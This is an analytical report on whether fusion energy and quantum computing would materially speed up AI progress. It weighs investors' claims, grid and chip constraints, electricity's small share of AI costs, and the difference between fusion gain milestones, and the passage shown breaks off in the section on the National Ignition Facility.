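# Fusion energy and quantum computing as inputs to AI progress: how plausible the claimed effects are

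## The claim and the conditions it must meet

Nuclear fusion powers the sun, and engineers in several countries are trying to build power plants that run on it. Quantum computing researchers are trying to build computers that use quantum physics to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than ordinary computers need. Both fields are older than the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI), and for most of their history they had little to do with AI. In the past few years, however, executives, investors and some scientists have come to expect fusion to supply electricity for the data centres where AI runs, and quantum computers to perform a kind of computation that ordinary chips cannot.

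The convergence claim, in its general form, is that fusion power, quantum computing or both will make AI capability grow materially faster than it otherwise would. The claim therefore depends on what would happen without these technologies. If a gas plant could power a data centre just as well as a fusion plant, using fusion would not speed up AI progress.

### Fusion and quantum computing in outline

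Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms into a heavier one. The product weighs slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass is released as energy. Existing nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if the fuel is extremely hot, at least 100 million degrees according to The Daily Upside's *Will Power-Hungry AI Be the Catalyst for a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough?*. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and no solid wall can hold it. Some designs confine it with magnetic fields. Others squeeze a pellet of fuel, for instance with lasers, so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. The usual fuel is a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which fuse into helium and release a fast neutron. In most designs a thick blanket around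 the plasma turns the neutron's energy into heat, which drives a turbine. Tritium is very rare in nature, so the plant must make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium. Fusion involves no chain reaction that could run out of control. The plant produces ordinary electricity, which a data centre can use just as it uses electricity from gas or sunlight.

An ordinary, or "classical", computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, whose state can be a blend of 0 and 1. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the blend, and the square of each one's size gives the chance of measuring a 0 or a 1. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about a million billion for 50 qubits, and a single operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits returns only n ordinary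 bits and destroys the rest of the information. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and researchers know how to do that only for some problems. Popular accounts often wrongly say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and picks the best. Qubits also make frequent errors. A fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects errors fast enough to run long calculations reliably, spreads each protected "logical" qubit over many physical ones.

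### Who makes the claim, and why

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, made a prominent version of the fusion claim in July 2026. At a company event in Tokyo, he predicted that AI data centres would need three terawatts of power by 2040, more than the world's current electricity consumption, according to The Straits Times' *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.5 trillion per year by 2040*. Gas would supply most of the power at first. "I think in 15 years, fusion will take its place," he said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son Sees Fusion Power As Key To AI's Future*. Son expects fusion to be cheaper and cleaner than its rivals, including the solar power stations in space that Elon Musk favours. He has campaigned against conventional nuclear power since the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, but he thinks fusion is safe.

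Son has a financial stake in both the fusion and AI halves of this forecast. One of SoftBank's funds joined a financing round for the American fusion company Helion in January 2025 (Helion, 2025). It invested again in June 2026, weeks before the Tokyo speech (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is on course to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026. The fusion stake doesn't prove bad faith, since someone who believed in fusion would naturally invest in it, but it does mean that his confidence adds little as independent evidence.

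Son's forecast is also weaker than it first sounds. He predicts that gas will power AI's growth and that fusion will then replace gas. AI could grow just as fast without that switch, unless gas ran short or fusion turned out to be far cheaper.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in January 2024, saying of AI's energy needs, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Fortune, 2024). He said the breakthrough could be fusion, radically cheaper solar power with storage, or something else at massive scale. Altman led a $500 million investment round in Helion in 2021. According to POWER's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*, he kept his stake when he left Helion's board in March 2026, while OpenAI was reportedly discussing buying electricity from Helion. He wants the price of intelligence and the price of energy to fall together, and regards OpenAI and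 Helion as parts of one project.

The strongest form of the claim is that fusion is indispensable. *Why Fusion Power Is the Answer to America's AI Challenge* (Kadish, 2026) calls it "a crucial technology required to secure the win" in an AI race with China. People who run fusion companies, or are about to, make similar claims. When Trump Media agreed to merge with the fusion developer TAE Technologies, its then chief executive, Devin Nunes, promised that fusion would "ensure America's A.I.-supremacy" (Fortune, 2025). Trump Media's shareholders vote on the merger on December 14, 2026, and would own about half of the combined company (Trump Media, 2026). Bob Mumgaard heads Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose investors include Google and the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia. Asked in Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO* whether fusion could realistically meet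 AI's demand this decade, he replied that it was "well poised", but then gave the early 2030s as the date for his first power plant.

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) states the quantum version more carefully. It predicts that the two fields will merge, and that the merger might ease machine learning's "escalating demand for data and computational power". Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and a co-founder of Bohr Quantum Technology, a quantum networking startup. Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory.

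On computation, Spiropulu and Neven start from the premise that AI has advanced mainly through scale, which now requires a great many chips and a great deal of energy. If a developer enlarges a model and its training data together, so that both have size n, each pass through the data takes work proportional to n². They point to a proposed quantum algorithm for certain neural networks in which the work per pass grows only with the logarithm of n, once the data has been loaded into a quantum memory. Loading takes work proportional to n but happens only once. With trillions of examples, the algorithm would greatly reduce the total work.

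Their separate argument about data does not need that memory. Molecules and materials follow quantum rules, which classical computers often simulate very slowly. A quantum computer could simulate these systems, and the results could train an ordinary AI model in areas where experiments are too expensive or impossible. They add that quantum states might store or transmit some kinds of information far more compactly than classical hardware, which would help wherever memory is the bottleneck.

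They acknowledge that the quantum memory is "still aspirational" and that many expect early machines to suit small datasets because the channel for getting data in and out is narrow. On whether the theoretical advantages will matter in practice, they write, "We don't know yet." They forecast that AI will have become quantum AI by its hundredth birthday, which falls in the 2050s if counted from the 1956 workshop that launched the field.

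The quantum version of the claim also has support outside the companies that build quantum computers. In *Policy considerations at the intersection of Quantum Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, Mohan calls it "widely acknowledged" that sufficiently advanced quantum devices could significantly accelerate AI. Mohan has much the same reservation about large datasets, and asks for more realistic public expectations about timing.

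Donald Clark, a British writer and entrepreneur in learning technology, links all three fields in *Holy Trinity of AI, Fusion and Quantum computing could create new future* (2024). He observes that big inventions are usually combinations. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined metal type, a press adapted from wine-making, cheap paper and oil-based ink. Clark thinks AI will be limited by energy and computation. Fusion would remove the first limit and quantum computing the second, while AI and quantum simulation would help solve fusion's engineering problems, in what he calls a virtuous circle. He expects the effects in the 2030s and 2040s. He declares no financial stake in either technology in the post. The printing analogy is good, but it slightly weakens his case, since by his own description Gutenberg combined technologies that had already "crossed usable thresholds".

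Governments have also begun to list the three together. Darío Gil, the US Energy Department's undersecretary for science, told Congress that AI and quantum computing would converge in "a scientific and technological revolution" and named fusion as another priority, according to Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025). Gil previously oversaw research at IBM, which builds quantum computers. He mostly argues that AI and quantum machines will be powerful instruments for science, which could be true even if AI doesn't improve any faster.

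### What AI capability grows from

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on its examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, treats it as a useful proxy for capability. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report.

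Compute is only one input to AI progress. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so halving the operations helps a developer as much as doubling the chips. The amount and quality of the data determine what a model can learn. Developers also use computation after training, when somebody runs the model. A system that works through a hard problem at length, or tries several approaches, often does better than the same system answering immediately. Developers can partly convert one input into another. For example, they can use computation to produce data by having a model generate practice problems for its successor.

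Electricity and processors come in through the computation, and a simple identity shows where:

computation done = power × operations per unit of energy × running time

A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 million joules every second. If its chips get 300 billion useful operations out of each joule, after allowing for cooling and idle time, the site performs 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 100 days that comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the scale of a very large training run in 2025. These are round numbers for illustration. Power plants and grids determine how much power the site can draw, chip designers mostly determine the operations per joule, and the number of days depends on how long the developer is willing to wait.

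Growth rates fit the identity too. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has been growing roughly four- to fivefold a year, or a little over two doublings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that power for frontier training runs has been doubling every year, which accounts for one of those doublings, and that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40% a year, which accounts for another half. The remainder, roughly 0.7 of a doubling, is close to the third of total scaling that Epoch AI attributes to longer training runs since 2018. These estimates cover different periods, so the match is only approximate.

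Developers will soon be unable to increase compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because newer chips and methods overtake them, and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. After that, for compute to keep growing 4.5-fold a year with efficiency gains of 40%, power would have to grow more than threefold a year instead of twofold. This is a serious reason to look at electricity, regardless of anyone's investments.

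Fusion would act on the first term of the identity by making power more plentiful or cheaper. A quantum computer would mostly act outside the identity. It could reduce the number of operations a task requires, or produce data that classical machines cannot.

### Binding constraints and counterfactual effects

Extra power immediately increases computation if a developer has chips idle for lack of power, but it has no effect if every chip is already running. If the developer owns N chips and each needs p watts, including its share of the cooling, a site with P watts can run N chips or P/p chips, whichever is smaller.

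The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of the other inputs doesn't help. It can differ between companies and regions, and it changes over time. A firm that solves its power problem may be short of chips a month later. Cost matters as well as physical shortage, because if electricity gets cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget can spend the savings on something else.

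The counterfactual effect of a technology on AI is the difference between progress with it and progress without it, allowing for the substitutes people would otherwise use. Suppose a fusion plant delivers one gigawatt (GW) to a data centre in 2038. If the owner would otherwise have bought a gigawatt from gas turbines that year at a similar price, the effect is about zero. If the owner would otherwise have waited two years for a grid connection, the effect is two years of that site's work.

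### The four conditions

Any version of the convergence claim has to meet four conditions:

1. The input that the technology supplies limits AI progress.
2. The technology arrives while that is still so.
3. It arrives at a scale that matters to the whole AI industry.
4. It beats the substitutes on cost, speed or performance.

The claim requires all four conditions to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the claim would have a 24% chance of being true.

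A thought experiment shows how important the first condition is. In it, a generator the size of a shipping container produces a gigawatt of free electricity, never breaks down and reaches any data centre the day after it is ordered. It meets the other three conditions as well as anything could. But chip factories have sold their whole output for the next two years, and every chip has a powered socket waiting. Developers install the generators, switch off their gas turbines and perform exactly as many operations as before. They save money, but not much. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, while chips and staff were the largest items. With the factories sold out, the savings cannot buy more chips. Even if they could, 6% more computation is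 about two weeks' growth at the recent rate.

That conversion into time gives a rough test of scale. If compute grows by a factor r each year, a one-off gain by a factor g brings progress forward by log g / log r years. At 4.5-fold annual growth, doubling the entire industry's compute gains five and a half months, and a tenfold increase gains about a year and a half. If power stopped growing and compute rose only with chip efficiency, at 40% a year, the same doubling would gain two years. A new source of electricity therefore matters most if existing sources have stopped growing, and the case for fusion partly assumes that they will.

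Timing also affects the other conditions, because the alternatives keep developing while a new technology matures. Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy's Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) cites electricity market models in which fusion plants that cost around $7,000 per kilowatt to build could reach 100 GW in total, about the size of today's US nuclear fleet, if market conditions are favourable. If rival technologies keep expanding aggressively, fusion would have to cost less than half as much to reach a similar total.

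Fusion would speed up AI progress only if other power sources could not expand to meet the same demand at a bearable price. If they can, each fusion plant mostly takes the place of something else that a utility would have built. Matt Miles, an executive at the fusion company Type One Energy, told Observer that fusion is not "fighting over the same megawatts" as other sources, because demand will be large enough for all of them. He may be right that fusion companies will find customers, but they could do so even if other sources were able to meet the demand.

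Quantum computers also have substitutes in conventional chips and better classical algorithms. Efficiency gains of 40% a year compound to a factor of about 29 over ten years, so a quantum machine that arrives in the late 2030s would have to outperform chips far more efficient than today's. A new classical algorithm can close the gap with a quantum machine even faster, because it runs on hardware developers already own.

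## Whether electricity is what limits AI

The case for fusion assumes that AI developers are short of electricity and would build more if they had it. There is good evidence of a shortage, especially in the United States. It is harder to tell whether the shortage limits AI and whether a new kind of power plant would relieve it, partly because people use "short of electricity" for several different problems.

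### How much power AI uses

Nobody meters AI's electricity use separately, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. Epoch AI added up the rated maximum power draw of all the AI chips the largest manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. That gives about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all those chips run at full power at the same time.

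The newest worldwide figures come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA puts the capacity of all data centres at 120 GW. It expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and would reach about 50 GW if the owners complete the construction they have started.

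Data centres use much less electricity than their capacity suggests. The same outlook projects that they will consume 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That equals a steady draw of 114 GW, less than half of their projected capacity of 240 GW that year. In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had put consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and forecast 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025.

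The American share is larger. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 (192 TWh) and will use 11.8% in 2030 (649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh). Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how heavily the chips will be used. If servers that answer users' requests run at 30% of their maximum instead of 20%, and draw more power when idle, the 2030 figure rises to 782 TWh. The projection is based on the hardware that customers plan to buy and doesn't consider whether the grid can power it.

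Forecasts of AI's electricity demand have climbed quickly. In July 2025, Anthropic's policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025) said that American AI was on track to need at least 50 GW by 2028. A month later, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that US AI demand was 5 GW and could pass 50 GW by 2030 (Huq, 2025). In July 2026, Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projected 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued. For comparison, all of American industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025.

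Announced projects add up to far more than this, but Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that announcing a project doesn't secure the power, land and political permission it needs. The IEA likewise doesn't expect all the data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland to go ahead, as their demand would far exceed the peak that the grid can support.

### The case that power is the bottleneck

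*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The most detailed argument for a similar claim is *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. It tracks 40,000 American generating units and forecasts when new ones will start up.

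A grid has to meet demand in its worst hour, with some plants broken down, and still keep a reserve. Planners therefore credit each plant only with its firm capacity, the amount they can count on when supply is tight. A new solar farm earns less credit than the one before it, because all solar farms produce at roughly the same hours and none produces after dark. Similarly, once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover most shortages of up to four hours, adding another does little about longer ones. So although Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, they count only about 15 GW a year of new firm capacity from all sources together, which has to serve factories and households as well as data centres.

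They then subtract peak demand and the required reserve from the firm supply. The remainder is the room for new customers, which is already close to zero across the country and turns negative in 2027. PJM, the largest American grid, serving an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, has reached that point. It buys capacity in advance by auction, and its auction for 2027–28 secured a 14.4% reserve against a 20% target, a gap of about 6.5 GW.

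New plants cannot close the gap quickly. Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver a gas turbine or the large transformer that connects a power station to the grid, up from about 18 months. As a result, a gas plant takes at least four years to develop instead of two. Developers in PJM have also abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing full connection agreements, largely because they could not get permits, equipment or finance.

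For data centre developers, this means power arrives later than promised. In an example from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 but later says it cannot deliver until 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers will not arrive sooner. The developer may have posted large financial guarantees, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

### The case that buyers can get round it

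*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers, argues against the view that electricity is what limits AI. Ostrovsky's guide explains the reasoning. Energy is cheap compared with the hardware it runs, so a company that can pay for the chips can almost certainly pay for the power, even at a price that would ruin an aluminium smelter. American generation has barely grown in decades, but demand hadn't grown either, and the real price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. The slow growth therefore reflects a lack of need for more power and is little evidence of how fast the country could build if it were needed.

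On-site gas is the fastest source of new power a company can buy. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Solar can also be built quickly. Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, told Cipher that solar with storage was the only way to meet the country's growth in demand. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power*, a Republican former energy regulator mostly agreed but thought some gas would be needed too.

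Data centres could also use existing grid capacity by drawing less power in the few hours when the grid is near its limit. Researchers at Duke University calculated that if new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.5%, American grids could take on nearly 100 GW of extra demand without new power plants, as Mother Jones (2025) reported. Each cut would last less than three hours on average. Ostrovsky gives 76 GW for a cut of 0.25%, which is equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. These figures are large because a grid built to meet peak demand has spare capacity in almost every other hour. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues doubt that it will spread soon because of commercial and regulatory obstacles.

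RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much power capacity rule changes could make available by 2030. Faster connection procedures, including letting new plants share the connections of existing ones, could free 65 to 130 GW. Faster permitting could add 16 to 54 GW, and better use of backup and on-site generators could add 11 to 106 GW. More efficient use of existing lines would add a little, bringing the total to 92 to 297 GW. Even the low end is close to Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for American AI in 2030. But the ranges are very wide, AI would have to share the capacity with other customers, and the estimates depend on several agencies acting quickly and together.

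| Way to get power | How soon | What limits it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas turbines, engines and fuel cells | 122 days for one 140 MW site; buyers of larger systems mostly ask for 2027–28 | Equipment supply, spare units, local air pollution | Ostrovsky; Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Large gas plant on the grid | At least four years | Turbines, transformers, permits | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
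| Solar and wind farms | One to five years | Little firm capacity without long storage | Tom's Hardware |
| Turning down at peak hours | No construction needed | Contracts, market rules, customers' tolerance | Mother Jones; Ostrovsky |
| New transmission lines | Three to five times as long as a renewable plant | Permits, regulation | Tom's Hardware |

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the grid is failing, but they don't conclude that AI will slow down. They expect developers to generate their own power at well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They also consider electricity's share of total cost mostly insignificant and headlines about delayed data centres often overblown.

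On-site power has also become more economical because some AI data centres now accept more downtime. Matching the grid's reliability on site means paying for a lot of equipment that usually stands idle. A traditional data centre aims to be up 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's own AI sites now aim for 99%, which allows about 88 hours, and have no backup generators.

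The IEA is more doubtful about on-site gas generation. It calculates that a site has to install 30% to 70% more gas generation than it needs, to cover breakdowns and the sharp swings in an AI site's demand. Because turbines are so scarce, it isn't sure that going off the grid saves time for the industry as a whole. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres, but satellite images show that only about a fifth have broken ground. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States, while SemiAnalysis suggests more than 40 GW by 2028.

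The gap is partly a disagreement about demand. SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual additions to American data centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. The 2030 addition alone would be 70% of what the IEA expects the whole world to add by the end of the decade. The IEA has revised its near-term outlook very little despite the boom, citing equipment shortages as one reason.

### What has happened since December 2025

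Epoch AI estimates that the record power capacity of a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so developers have kept building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that getting past the big turbine makers' production limits "proved far easier than many had feared", because newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells took the orders. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre programme, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 and is projected to have more than 9 GW in 2029. The programme may be off to a slow start, or the figure may be low just because most of its sites are still under construction.

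Chips have also stayed scarce. The fast memory that AI chips need ran short over the winter, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Its November outlook lists advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the constraints on data centres. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply.

The price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This doesn't show whether chips or power are scarce, because customers rent chips that are already running, and a shortage of powered buildings would raise rents just as a shortage of chips would. A better test is whether new chips sit in warehouses waiting for power. At CoreWeave, a large cloud company, the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it fell from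 about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of that year. CoreWeave is only one company, and a well-prepared one, but a general shortage of power should have lengthened its wait.

Money could become the limit first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that capital spending at five big technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, although a case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Power looks like one of several inputs in short supply at once. It may well be what limits a developer in Northern Virginia whose utility connection date keeps slipping, but the evidence doesn't support singling it out for the industry as a whole.

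### Which shortage a fusion plant could relieve

Total electrical energy, measured in TWh per year, is the least scarce part of the power supply AI needs. The IEA forecasts that data centres will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and the world has plenty of gas, sunlight and wind to generate more. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School, interviewed in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, says that overall supply is adequate but that reliable capacity is missing in the right place at the right time. Fusion is best known for its almost unlimited fuel, but AI developers are not short of fuel.

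Power is scarce at particular places and dates. A site in Ohio can't use surplus power from Texas if no line connects them, or get power this year from a plant that opens in 2031. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that debates over gas, nuclear and solar distract from the more basic problem of delivering power where customers need it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by choosing sites where power is available, as they already do. Some take over former cryptocurrency mines because these have large grid connections. Developers could also spread one training run over several linked sites. Ostrovsky expects them to do that if a single run comes to need 10 GW, since the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW.

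A fusion plant beside a data centre would supply power where it is needed, including at night. But Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects his first plant only in the early 2030s. Early plants might also count for little as firm capacity, because planners give credit for reliability and a new kind of machine has no record of it. On-site gas systems often consist of many small units, so one breakdown removes only a small share of the power. A site that relied on a single fusion plant would lose all its power when the plant stopped, so it would presumably need a grid connection or a second set of generators.

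Fusion would slightly worsen the third shortage, that of grid equipment. A fusion plant needs transformers and breakers like any other power station, and most designs also need a steam turbine and a generator. Building the plant at the data center would avoid long transmission lines, but an on-site gas plant does that too.

The electricity shortage may also have eased by the time fusion arrives. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect new gas plants to pick up from 2028 and think the 2030s will probably bring a major expansion of transmission. If they are right, fusion companies are justifying their plants with a late-2020s shortage that will be over before the plants open.

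Demand might still outgrow all of this. The IEA thinks data centres could use considerably more electricity after 2030 than its central forecast, and Son's three terawatts would be far more again. At that scale, gas or public tolerance for it might run short. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines, according to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites, and communities have begun to resist new data centres. A clean source of firm power would be worth more if demand grew that much, but the supply of chips and capital would have to grow just as fast. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed the rest of the world's AI computing capacity, fourfold annual growth would require this spending to more than double every year. It considers that feasible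 only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### What cheaper electricity would buy

Suppose fusion arrives and is very cheap. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

OpenAI's spending is the best public evidence of what the rest of such a site costs. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If it averaged 1.25 GW, each gigawatt cost about $12.8 billion for the year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, and outside forecasts put its capacity at 5 to 6 GW by that December, which implies a similar price. This price is rent, so it covers the chips, the buildings, the cloud company's profit and the electricity. Electricity is about 4% of the total, within the range Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models.

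If electricity were half the price, the gigawatt would cost $12.54 billion a year, and the same budget would buy 2.1% more computation. If electricity were free, the gigawatt would cost $12.27 billion, and the budget would buy 4.3% more. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so these gains equal about five and ten days of growth, respectively, if there are chips to buy with the savings.

The rent is the least reliable figure here, because a company that owns its data centres doesn't pay a landlord's profit. But even if its true cost were half the rent, free electricity would let it buy only 9% more computation, a gain of about three weeks. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If electricity was 4% of that, free power would have saved it about $400 million.

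Getting power sooner is worth far more than getting it cheaply. At OpenAI's price, one month of a 1 GW site's computation rents for about $1.07 billion, which is what two years of its electricity costs. An owner could pay three times the normal price for power for a year to open one month earlier, and roughly break even. This is why developers accept inefficient generators and 70% spare capacity, and why a cheap plant that takes years to build appeals less to them than to an ordinary utility.

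Other sources of progress reduce costs far more than free electricity would. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall as much in six days as they would if electricity were free, and as much in three days as they would if its price halved. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. On their figures, matching the saving from free electricity would take between a week and ten days.

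These rates measure how quickly an existing level of ability gets cheaper, which is easier than reaching a new one. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. Frontier developers will therefore keep wanting more power even as each task needs less. On Ostrovsky's projection of 100 GW for American AI in 2030, a 1 GW fusion plant would add 1%. If power were the only constraint, that would allow two or three days of growth at the recent rate.

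## Fusion power: what has been achieved and what is promised

No one has yet sold electricity from a fusion machine. One American laboratory has produced more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to the target, and two American companies have promised power plants, one for 2028 and the other for the early 2030s. It is hard to tell from announcements how close these plants are, because people use phrases such as "net energy" and "breakeven" for several different achievements.

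### The milestones

Plasma gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy put into the fuel. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) defines scientific breakeven as the point where Q passes 1. In laser experiments, the divisor is all the laser energy that reaches the target, so laboratories usually call the ratio target gain.

Wall-plug gain is the same fusion energy divided by the electricity the heating equipment consumed. This ratio is always lower, because lasers and radio transmitters waste part of their electricity. Even with a wall-plug gain above 1, a power plant may have no electricity to sell, because a steam turbine converts less than half of the fusion heat into electricity.

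A machine produces electricity from fusion if it converts any fusion energy into electric current, even if it uses more electricity than it generates. Net electricity is what a plant has left to sell after powering all its own equipment. Continuous commercial output means selling net electricity day and night for years, with only short breaks for repairs. A plant could produce net electricity for an hour and still be far from continuous commercial output. The Japanese developer Helical Fusion lists net electricity, continuous operation and ease of maintenance as separate requirements.

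| Milestone | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma or target gain above 1 | More fusion energy than heating energy | One laser facility, since December 2022; no machine that confines plasma with magnets |
| Wall-socket gain above 1 | More fusion energy than the heating equipment used in electricity | Nobody |
| Electricity from fusion | Any electric current that comes from fusion | The current goal of Helion's prototype |
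| Net electricity | Electricity left over after the plant's own use | Nobody |
| Continuous commercial output | Net electricity for years, with few stoppages | Nobody |

John Lawson, the British engineer who worked out the basic conditions for a fusion reactor in the 1950s, put the threshold for a useful reactor at a gain of 2, as Wurzel and Hsu point out. He assumed that a generator could turn a third of all the heat back into electricity. At a gain of 2, each unit of heating yields two units of fusion energy, which makes three units of heat in total, and a third of that supplies the next unit of heating. Such a reactor would produce just enough electricity to keep itself running, and only if its heating equipment wasted no energy.

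### From fusion power to electricity

Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build a power plant called ARC in Virginia. In June 2026 the company announced that ARC would turn about 1.1 GW of fusion power into 400 MW of net electricity (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The steps below show where the energy goes between those two company figures, using round values for illustration.

1. Deuterium–tritium fusion gives about 80% of its energy to neutrons and 20% to helium nuclei. Out of 1,100 MW, the neutrons carry 880 MW and the helium 220 MW.
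2. Helium nuclei are electrically charged, so the magnetic field traps them and they heat the plasma. Radio-frequency equipment adds, say, another 40 MW. In steady running all 260 MW then leaks out of the plasma and heats the surrounding surfaces.
3. Neutrons have no charge. They fly through the inner wall and stop in the blanket, where reactions with lithium release perhaps 10% more energy. The blanket collects about 970 MW.
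4. The plant now has about 1,230 MW of heat. A turbine that converts 42% of it generates about 515 MW of electricity.
5. The radio-frequency equipment needs 80 MW of electricity to deliver its 40 MW. Pumps, refrigeration for the magnets and everything else take another 35 MW, which leaves 400 MW to sell.

Nearly two-thirds of the fusion power never reaches a customer. On these assumptions the plasma gain is 27.5 (1,100 divided by 40). Keeping the fusion power the same and changing only the gain shows how little a gain above 1 guarantees:

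| Plasma gain | Heating power | Electricity generated | Plant's own use | Left for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 MW | 960 MW | 2,235 MW | −1,275 MW |
| 2 | 550 MW | 730 MW | 1,135 MW | −405 MW |
| 10 | 110 MW | 545 MW | 255 MW | 290 MW |
| 27.5 | 40 MW | 515 MW | 115 MW | 400 MW |

This plant would break even at a gain of nearly 4. Above a gain of 10, improving the plasma further adds fairly little, and the plant's usefulness depends mostly on whether the rest of the equipment works.

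### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is the only machine that has achieved a gain above 1. It fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. The beams produce X-rays, which blast away the capsule's outer layer, and the recoil crushes the fuel until it fuses. NIF first passed a gain of 1 in December 2022, when it reached 1.5.

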